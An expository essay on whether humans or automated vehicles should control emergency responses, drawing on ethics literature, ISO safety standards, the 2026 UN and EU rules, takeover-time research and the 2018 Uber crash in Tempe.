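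Much depends on which human drivers the machine must be safer than. Because a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, an autonomous car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. A consequentialist would introduce it as soon as doing so would reduce total deaths. Someone who gives more weight to duties to each individual might wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even than the best one. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close the gap between these standards quickly, and think governments should reason as utilitarians about public health in any case.

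Sparrow and Howard compare a machine driving with a person driving. Judging an emergency override requires comparing the machine alone with the machine and a person who can interrupt it. A car could be far safer than any human driver and still benefit from an occasional correction, much as a good pilot benefits from a co-pilot. Their argument therefore supports a ban on overrides only if people's interruptions do more harm than good. Their points about attention make this plausible for sudden emergencies, but less so for a gentle stop.

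### Can a user have a duty to intervene?

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) ask in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* whether it would be right to hold users responsible for crashes because they failed to pay attention and intervene. If autonomous cars cut accidents by 15%, and a duty to intervene would lower the death rate by another 15%, users would seem to have a moral obligation to watch the road, but only for dangers they could reasonably anticipate and react to in time.

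Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that people could prevent accidents by intervening once cars drive at least as safely as the average person. Between 2005 and 2009, German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres. In a safer car, a user with nothing else to do might have to stay alert for 2 million kilometres to prevent one accident. At 15,000 kilometres a year, that would take more than 130 years. People may also override the system when there is no danger. As cars improve, such mistakes could cause more accidents than useful interventions prevent.

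Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider it a form of defamation to blame people for a death if people typically can't intervene effectively. The state would be saying that a person's inattention caused a death they never had a real chance to prevent. Instead, all users could share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all benefit from a practice that puts others at risk.

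The defamation argument counts against a duty to intervene, but not necessarily against allowing intervention. Removing the override requires evidence that mistaken interventions outweigh useful ones, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say only that this is possible and that better data would have to settle it.

### Germany's ethics commission

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) largely favored leaving emergencies to the vehicle. Under its rules, the vehicle must enter a "safe condition" without human assistance in an emergency, and designers must make abrupt handovers to the driver virtually unnecessary. Where a driver shares the task, it must be clear at all times who is in control, and a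 handover must include an appropriate transition period. If there is no time for one, the vehicle keeps control until it reaches a minimal risk condition, provided that this keeps its users and others as safe as possible.

The commission did not go as far as Sparrow and Howard. It would license automated systems only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, but it held that a general gain in safety can't by itself justify making them compulsory. It argued that human autonomy includes the freedom to make objectively unreasonable decisions, such as driving more aggressively, and that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom."

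The appeal to freedom is a rather weak answer to Sparrow and Howard, whose concern is the people an aggressive driver endangers, because those people haven't chosen the risk. It is stronger when drivers mainly endanger themselves, but someone who cancels emergency braking in front of a pedestrian risks another person's life. Although the commission defends a general freedom to drive, its preference for vehicle control when there is no time to hand over fits this distinction fairly well.

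### Being right on average and being right this time

A machine with a good safety record can still be wrong in a particular case. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving pointed out that a programmer has to judge a situation in general terms, while the person in it can respond to its details. It applied this criticism to its own rule that a vehicle should damage property if this prevents injury to people. The rule could backfire if the property is a road tanker that spills oil or equipment that supplies power to a large city. The commission kept the rule anyway because it was technically feasible and had the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases.

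Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer part of this objection by judging a safety feature on the risks known when people choose it. A glued-in windscreen may occasionally delay a rescue long enough for someone to bleed to death, but before any accident, having one is in every car user's interest. The argument holds only if the feature doesn't raise the risk for an identifiable group. If automatic braking made the roads more dangerous for motorcyclists, they could object that it made others safer by putting them at greater risk.

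Their answer justifies installing the response, but it doesn't tell a driver what to do when the car brakes and there seems to be nothing ahead. Here the defender of the machine can reply that the driver can't reliably tell a false alarm from a real one. Say the response is wrong in a share $p$ of activations, and that people override a share $h$ of the wrong responses and a share $f$ of the right ones. If $B$ is the average benefit of correcting a wrong response and $C$ the average harm of spoiling a right one, the override helps overall only if

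$$p\,h\,B > (1-p)\,f\,C$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 activations are wrong, and people override half of the wrong responses but only 2% of the right ones. They correct 50 mistakes and spoil 198 good responses, so only about one override in five is correct. If $B$ and $C$ are equal, these overrides do more harm than good. The net harm is greater if cancelling justified braking does more harm than unnecessary braking.

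These numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. If 10% of activations are wrong, the same people correct 500 mistakes and spoil 180 good responses. People also do better if they spotted the plastic bag before the car braked for it. Designers can help by making the override take some deliberate effort, if this stops more startled reactions than considered ones. But if one in ten of a car's emergency stops were wrong, its manufacturer could probably prevent more harm by fixing the trigger than by relying on drivers to correct it.

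## The case for controlling the risk during development

A manufacturer whose cars brake for plastic bags can do something that no driver can, which is to change the trigger before anyone buys the car. Many safety engineers would start there. They don't necessarily take a side on who should have the last word in an emergency, but they think the question comes late, since by then the developers have usually decided most of what will happen. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

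1. In some emergencies, the harm happens before any person could intervene effectively.
2. What the system does in those emergencies follows from choices that its developers made earlier about the trigger, the decision rule and the action.
3. People control an outcome only if they act while they can still change it.
4. So in those emergencies, people can control the outcome only by controlling the developers' choices at the time the developers make them.

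The conclusion applies only to emergencies that fit the first premise. Full braking at short range fits it well, as the 20-metre example showed. A gentle stop that takes 7 seconds may not, and a vehicle waiting on the hard shoulder for a remote assistant doesn't. In those cases an override can prevent harm that the developers failed to prevent, so the argument doesn't imply that overrides are useless. But overrides also depend on decisions made during development, when somebody has to decide whether to fit one, who can use it and how hard they have to press.

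In the previous section's invented example, drivers corrected 50 of 100 false activations but spoiled 198 justified ones. An engineer who halved the number of false activations would remove just as many mistakes without spoiling any justified ones, provided that the change didn't also make the car miss real obstacles. That condition is hard to meet, because the easiest way to stop a car from braking for plastic bags is to make it wait for stronger evidence, and it may then brake too late for a child in a grey coat.

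The second premise is strongest when the rule is simple, as in the hydraulic prototype of Beyerer and colleagues. It is weaker for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that people have limited insight into how such a model decides, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of a crash. Developers still choose the model's training data, tests and conditions of use, but they can't point to a line of code that sets the braking threshold. They can regain some direct control by adding a separate emergency response with a fixed rule.

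Even someone who accepts the argument's premises may object that it moves control from the person in danger to an employee of a company that wants to sell the product. The employee has months to think, but may spend them worrying about complaints and deadlines, and may fail to foresee the emergency. People who favor controlling the risk during development therefore rarely want to leave the decision to developers alone. They want standards for how developers decide, a written argument that outsiders can check, and laws that hold the company responsible for the result.

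### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

Engineers in many industries rank safety measures in much the same order. Under ISO 12100, the general international standard for machinery safety, designers first remove the hazard or reduce it through design. They then add safeguards against what remains, and rely on warnings and instructions last.

A driverless shuttle that halts wherever it is when a sensor fails could stop on a railway crossing. The operating company could remove this hazard by choosing a route without a crossing. If it can't, the developers could program the shuttle to enter the crossing only when there is room on the far side, and to roll clear before it stops. As a last resort, they could put up a notice telling passengers to get out and whom to call. Unlike a change of route, the notice works only if somebody reads it, believes it and gets the door open in time.

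Overrides rank fairly low in this order. ISO 12100 treats an emergency-stop button as a complementary measure, and its companion standard, ISO 13850, rules out using one as a substitute for safeguards. An override that drivers can learn about only from the owner's manual ranks lower still, because it is in effect an instruction. The Boeing 777's heavy wheel ranks higher because the pilot can feel the limit without having read about it.

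The order doesn't settle every choice. Removing automatic braking would eliminate false braking, but it would also bring back the crashes that automatic braking prevents. Developers also need a way to decide how much effort to devote to each remaining hazard.

### How ISO 26262 counts on the driver

For cars, engineers usually use ISO 26262, the international standard for *functional safety*, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. They take each possible malfunction in each relevant driving situation and rate it in three ways. *Severity* (S0 to S3) is how badly the malfunction could injure people. *Exposure* (E0 to E4) is how often cars are in that situation. *Controllability* (C0 to C3) is the estimated share of drivers or other people involved who could avert the harm. A higher C number means fewer people could, so C3 is the worst rating.

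Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a grade from A to D, with D demanding the most rigorous development. The standard gives the grades in a table, but for ratings of 1 and above they follow a simple sum:

$$S + E + C = 10 \Rightarrow D, \quad 9 \Rightarrow C, \quad 8 \Rightarrow B, \quad 7 \Rightarrow A$$

Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a fault could make a car brake fully on a busy motorway. A crash at that speed can kill, so the engineers rate severity S3. They rate exposure E4 because cars spend much of their time in such traffic. The grade then depends on whether the driver would cancel the braking in time, or the driver behind would brake or swerve in time.

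| Controllability | Share of people who could usually avert the harm | Grade at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | 90% to just under 99% | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | D |

The grade affects how the company designs, reviews and tests the system, as well as the target for hardware reliability. At grade D, the usual target for random hardware failures that could cause the hazard is fewer than one per 100 million hours of operation, ten times stricter than at B or C. Developers therefore have to do more work in advance when fewer people could step in.

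ISO 26262 therefore gives overrides a role in the development view. A good override can improve the controllability rating and lower the grade. This also means that manufacturers have a financial reason to believe in their drivers, and it is hard to check whether they are right. If a share $p$ of all drivers can avert the harm, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen test drivers all succeed is $p^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the true share is at least $p$, the manufacturer needs $n$ successes without a failure, where

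$$p^n \le 0.05$$

An annex to the standard accepts 20 successes out of 20 as reasonable support for C2. But by this formula, 20 successes show only that about 86% of drivers can cope, slightly below the 90% that C2 assumes. The manufacturer would need 29 drivers to succeed without a failure to show 90%, and 299 to show 99%. Few companies would run a test that large for every malfunction, and the annex suggests using expert judgement for C1 instead. Test drivers are also probably more alert than somebody driving home from work.

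The occupants of a robotaxi without pedals can do little to avert harm, so engineers can count only on people outside it, such as the driver behind, to react. Many malfunctions that a driver could have corrected should therefore move to C3, the least controllable class. If regulators let manufacturers omit the brake pedal, as NHTSA has proposed, developers have to make up for the missing driver with more reliable systems.

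### Systems that are inadequate without being broken

A car can meet grade D and still brake for a plastic bag. Its sensors, wiring and software may all work as specified, but the radar or image classifier can't tell the bag from something solid. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards caused by a function's inadequate specification or performance. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the assistance system seems so competent.

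Engineers using ISO 21448 look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in which an inadequacy leads to dangerous behaviour. For false braking, these might include a metal bridge over the road, low sun or steam from a manhole. The engineers can then improve the sensors or the software, restrict the conditions in which the function is allowed to operate, or give the driver more authority. They then test the known scenarios.

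Developers also have to search for hazardous scenarios they don't know about. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to shrink the set of unknown ones, for instance by driving long distances on public roads or varying scenarios at random in simulation. They can't eliminate the unknown ones entirely, so they have to decide how much residual risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the system after release.

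A separate standard, ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024), classifies the minimal risk manoeuvres that automated vehicles use to stop in an emergency and sets minimum requirements for them in light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It doesn't cover how the vehicle detects a failure or decides to start a manoeuvre, because so many cases can lead to one and "there is no general agreement on classification of those cases in the industry". Manufacturers' practices differ most on the trigger and the decision rule, but the argument for controlling risk during development depends heavily on both.

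Two examples in *Minimal risk condition*, a definition by the British standards body BSI, illustrate how much is left to judgement. A vehicle with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with damaged forward lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) might halt immediately. Both responses seem sensible, but a developer still has to decide which faults count as minor and which make it too dangerous to reach the shoulder.

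### What a safety case adds

The authors of a safety case start from the broad claim that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use, and break it into smaller claims until they can support each with evidence. The developers of the driverless shuttle might claim that it can stop anywhere on its route after a sensor failure without creating an unreasonable risk. To support this, they could argue that:

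- The shuttle detects the failure before it has travelled more than a few metres, as fault-injection tests show.
- It can stop within the distance that its remaining sensors cover, as track tests show for dry and wet roads.
- No place on the route is more dangerous to stop in than to drive through, as a survey of the route shows.
- Staff can reach the vehicle before the stop causes other dangers, as the company's drills show.

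An outsider can challenge each step of the written reasoning, and might point out that nobody tested on ice or that the survey missed a railway crossing. If the developers argue that passengers will press a stop button, the outsider can ask how many passengers found it. The written reasons also help meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control, because others can still find out who approved a threshold, and why, after the engineer who chose it has left.

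The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a recently completed safety case. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work on the safety case would have revealed the danger from fuel near a hot air duct. Those involved had assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe, and treated the document largely as paperwork. Haddon-Cave thought Britain should keep safety cases but make them much shorter and more honest about risk. Still, his review is good evidence that requiring a safety case doesn't by itself make people think harder about an emergency.

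### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN vote of 24 June 2026 covered two closely related texts on automated driving. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July that Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore can't enter into force before late January 2027. Countries that support the global technical regulation still have to decide whether to put it into their own law. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by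 the US law firm Sidley, the United States almost certainly won't.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that both texts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning company processes that cover everything from development to vehicles already on the road, and auditors must check it regularly. The manufacturer must also investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis.

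The requirements for the driving itself are broad, and the January 2026 draft set no numerical thresholds for them. Under that draft, which Sidley quotes, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. It must also drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that would let manufacturers choose how to apply this comparison, as long as they explain their choice. The comparison is fairly easy to apply to ordinary driving, but it is less clear what a competent driver would do in a car that has just lost half its sensors.

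The rules distinguish features that can rely on a *fallback user*, a person who takes over when the system prompts them to, from features that don't need one. SAE argued in April 2026 that, with either kind of feature, a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, as reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

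Manufacturers largely decide how a vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the rules set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. The vehicle should normally be stationary with its parking brake on, but it could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking spot. A car stopped in a fast lane at night is in more danger than one in a parking spot, so developers still make the most important choice about the end state. In September 2026, Canada proposed requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach one.

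The group preparing the guidance also discussed what counts as a failure to reach this condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the group's July 2026 draft includes the case in which the vehicle doesn't reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer defined in the safety case. The group removed provisions on the choice of stopping place and postponed the question of places that contribute to a later collision. The vehicle is therefore judged in important part against the manufacturer's own plan, and a vehicle that correctly carries out a bad plan could pass. This makes it more important that somebody outside the company reads the safety case critically.

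The rules also give little detail on how to test the fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposed guidance on what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response. Manufacturers would explain which scenarios they used and how many, but the proposal removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A manufacturer could still test 299 drivers, or test far fewer and explain why. In September 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment method in the text.

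A user's request to take control only starts a deactivation procedure, and the system checks whether the user is "suitably engaged". GlobalAutoRegs reports on several papers from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, that would change this check and the procedure around it. The check currently includes contact with the steering wheel. The papers would instead require the user to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the transition.

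Under the same proposals, the system would give up control gradually as the user takes over, and could take it back if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. If the user wasn't ready when time ran out, the system would end the procedure, report the reason, and either continue driving or fall back to a stop. The papers also warn that readers could misinterpret the current text as requiring the system to start deactivation whenever a user asks. They propose that the vehicle go straight to its fallback if there isn't enough time for a safe handover to a fallback user.

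The working group may reject these proposals. They would give the machine more authority than it has under UN Regulation 152, which lets the driver interrupt emergency braking. The check makes sense for a user who has just woken up and grabbed the wheel. However, it measures attention and posture, which are weak evidence of whether the user has a good reason to intervene. A user who has spotted a danger that the sensors missed must pass the same check as one who is merely nervous, and may lose time doing so.

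### Articles 9 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines control during development with human oversight during use. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must then eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those they can't eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. ISO 12100 uses essentially the same order.

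Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so a provider could argue that an overseer can do nothing during a response lasting half a second. The Act also assumes that the system has a safe state to halt in, which a car on a motorway may not have.

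Neither article applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start dates of the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices.

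Under Article 2, these high-risk requirements don't apply directly to vehicles under EU type approval or to civil aircraft. The Commission only has to take the requirements into account when it writes later rules on AI safety components for these products. Automated cars in the EU instead have to meet the type-approval rules for automated driving systems. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, those rules cover the manufacturer's safety management system, traffic scenarios, the results of virtual testing, and the data that manufacturers must report from vehicles in use.

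Many simple emergency responses may also fall outside the Act because its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules defined entirely by people. A switch that cuts the power at a fixed temperature is probably not an AI system, while a response that starts when a trained model recognises a pedestrian probably is. This boundary makes some sense because a fixed rule is easier to inspect than a trained model, but a badly chosen temperature can be just as dangerous.

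### Moving the blame to where the choices were

If the choices that determine the outcome happen during development, blaming the person nearest the controls is often unfair. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

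One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the emergency cooling. A relief valve had stuck open, but an indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Years earlier, an engineer had chosen what the light would show. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but in a situation that the aircraft's designers had helped to create.

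Elish doesn't claim that operators are never at fault, and in some cases the operator and the company both are. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. It also found that the company had assessed risks poorly and had done too little about the inattention that comes with watching an automated car. The driver's job was to brake when necessary, and her brake pedal worked, so she deserved some of the blame. But only she faced criminal charges, although managers had also made choices that contributed to the death.

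Britain has tried to prevent this with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A manufacturer or software developer must obtain authorisation before putting a self-driving car on the road. It then becomes the *authorised self-driving entity*, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. The government must publish safety principles requiring these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a car falls short, the regulator can order changes or impose fines. The company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant facts, and the penalties are higher if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

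Someone who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is a *user-in-charge*. That person generally can't be guilty of offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Victims can usually claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 law, and the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident. With driver assistance, by contrast, the driver stays responsible throughout under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises.

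The Act is still mostly a framework. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, so we don't yet know how courts would treat a crash. A user-in-charge also loses the immunity if they ignore a request to take over for the whole of the permitted period and beyond. Whether this is fair depends on whether that period gives an ordinary person enough time to understand what is happening. If it doesn't, the law will again create a moral crumple zone in these cases, with users blamed for crashes they had little chance to prevent.

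The Act also affects whether people will want to intervene. A user-in-charge who takes control becomes an ordinary driver again and is legally responsible for what happens next. This discourages careless interventions, which the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission treated as a danger to prevent in the report that led to the Act. It may also discourage useful ones. A person who sees that the car is about to stop on a railway crossing is legally safer leaving it alone, because moving it would make them responsible for the driving.

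## Whether people have time to intervene during an emergency

Drivers take two to three seconds on average to make a first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals after the car signals for help. That is quick enough if the signal comes ten seconds ahead, but too slow to affect emergency braking that lasts 1.7 seconds. Some drivers take far longer, and the first movement is often a poor one.

### How quickly drivers take over, and how well

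In one of the most influential experiments, reported in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator, told them the automation was flawless, and gave them a screen-based task that kept their eyes off the road. After about 14 minutes on a simulated motorway at up to 120 km/h, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane, and the car issued a takeover request at the same moment. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had 7. A second group drove the same route manually and got no warning.

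| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking (mean) | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering (mean) | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving (mean) | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving (mean) | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given two more seconds took at least one second longer to act. They still braked or swerved about three times as hard as people who had been driving all along. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The experimenters had kept the next lane empty, but on a real motorway some of these drivers might have hit another car. In the 5-second group, three people stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder when they didn't need to.

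After exclusions, only 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones remained, so the difference in peak acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups could be due to chance. The difference between automated and manual driving is more convincing because it appeared at both warning times.

Gold and colleagues counted a movement as deliberate once the driver had turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way. Drivers usually get their hands on the wheel earlier, after about 1.5 to 1.8 seconds in similar experiments. A sensor in the steering wheel would then register that the driver is back, although the driver may not yet have worked out what is wrong. The missed shoulder checks suggest that drivers may make even the first deliberate movement before they understand the situation.

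Drivers who watch the road throughout also respond less well after automation. In *Engaging with highly automated driving*, Louw, Merat and Jamson (2015) had 16 young drivers avoid a stationary car 6.5 seconds ahead in a desktop simulator. After one minute of automation, the drivers began steering later than in manual driving and then changed lanes more sharply, whether they had been watching the road or reading aloud from a tablet. Nobody crashed with 6.5 seconds to respond, but the scenario was easy and the drivers practised it repeatedly.

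People take longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control when prompted, with no hazard ahead. According to the magazine Eureka, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. This appears to be the source of the 2-to-26-second range that Calvert and colleagues cite. Drivers who had been reading a newspaper were slower and varied more than those who had been monitoring the system. A review summarised by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* found that drivers took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure.

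The 25.7-second figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long the slowest driver would need in an emergency, but it does show how long a driver can take when the request to take over is not urgent. *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers plan for the range of drivers as well as the average. A warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many others.

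The largest synthesis is by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, who combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Comparing conditions within the same study, they found that:

- drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a long time budget than when they had a short one;
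- holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds;
- drivers were a full second faster the second time they had to take over.

The first result means that a fast takeover may be a bad sign, since people react fastest when the situation is already urgent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should give drivers enough time, for instance with longer-range sensors, rather than aim for short takeover times.

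Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and turned this into a simple measure, the *takeover buffer*:

$$\text{takeover buffer} = \text{time budget} - \text{takeover time}$$

With the average braking times from Gold and colleagues, the buffer is 2.9 seconds after a 5-second warning and 3.9 seconds after a 7-second one. The driver has to do all the braking or swerving in that time. If the buffer is negative, the car crashes before the driver starts to brake. Liang and colleagues want the buffer to be positive but small, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that cars adapt the warning to the driver and the situation, but they present the underlying relationship as a hypothesis that nobody has yet quantified.

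### What the simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know that nobody can die, which may slow their responses. Other features of these experiments probably make people look faster than they would be in their own cars. Most of the studies tested the same person more than once, and people respond one second faster on their second attempt, whereas a car owner might get only one urgent request a year. The averages usually excluded people who didn't respond at all, although they are the most likely to crash. Drivers received a takeover request in 93% of the observations, but a car that has failed to notice a hazard can't issue one.

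Zhang and colleagues say their data can't show how much warning is safe, because crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. But one earlier review they summarise concluded that anything under 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another concluded that 10 seconds seemed adequate.

Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles, reported by four manufacturers, with a mean time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. The people in those cars were probably mostly test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the difference may be due more to attention than to the use of simulators. Using 1.14 seconds for a driver who is watching a film would be a mistake.

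### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why intervention is so hard. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and power stations, where automation ran the process and an operator stepped in when something went wrong. She pointed out that designers who consider people unreliable still leave them the tasks that the designers couldn't automate. Those tasks tend to be the hardest, and automation takes away what the operator needs to perform them.

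Manual skill deteriorates first. After months of only watching the process, an operator who used to adjust it smoothly may overcorrect and make it oscillate. The operator then can't easily tell whether the process is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Yet operators mostly need manual control when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

People also lose awareness of the current situation, and regaining it takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment had five or seven seconds. They probably did not know what was behind them when the request came, and many relied on a glance in the side mirror to find out.

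Studies of vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for a very rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can, even an attentive person can't check them in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

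The evidence for these claims is uneven. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, found little experimental evidence that automation erodes skill, partly because a proper test would need to compare people who agree to give up the automation for a long time with people who keep using it. In older laboratory work, people retained tracking skills, which resemble steering, rather well after a year or two, but forgot step-by-step procedures more readily. De Winter and colleagues also mention studies in which automation improved drivers' awareness of the road, because motivated drivers used their spare attention to look around. Drivers thus tend strongly to lose awareness when they have something they would rather do than watch the road, as nearly everyone in an automated car does.

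Bainbridge advised that a process that can fail within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. In slower failures, operators can gain some time with well-practised manual responses. She added that the best automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

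### The last six seconds in Tempe

The software in the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 left the emergencies that developed fastest to the person in the driving seat. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the vehicle's data and a camera facing the driver. The SUV was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a lit road at night.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
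|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
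| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the SUV's path, determines that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second wait | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still waiting | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the wait, starts a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | | Impact at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had 5.6 seconds to respond, more than Gold and colleagues gave half their drivers, but it lost the first 4.4 seconds because of how its developers had designed the tracking. According to the newsletter article *Blind Spot*, each new classification reset Herzberg's tracking history, so the system kept treating her as a newly detected object even though she was walking steadily across the road. The developers also hadn't programmed the system to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, as Smart Cities Dive reported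 from the NTSB's findings.

The system then held back emergency action for one second. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed this delay to give the system time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over. But the system alerted the driver only at the end of that second, so she had no warning during the time she was supposed to take over.

After the one-second delay, the vehicle still didn't brake hard, because it was designed to make an emergency stop only if that could prevent the crash. Uber also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

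A rough calculation shows how the wait and the braking rule affected the impact speed. *Blind Spot* gives the SUV's speed 1.2 seconds before impact as 40 mph, which puts it about 21 metres from Herzberg. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to build up and then slowed the car at 8 m/s², braking straight away would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, a speed pedestrians survive much more often. If the same braking had started a second later, the car would have reached her before the brakes took effect.

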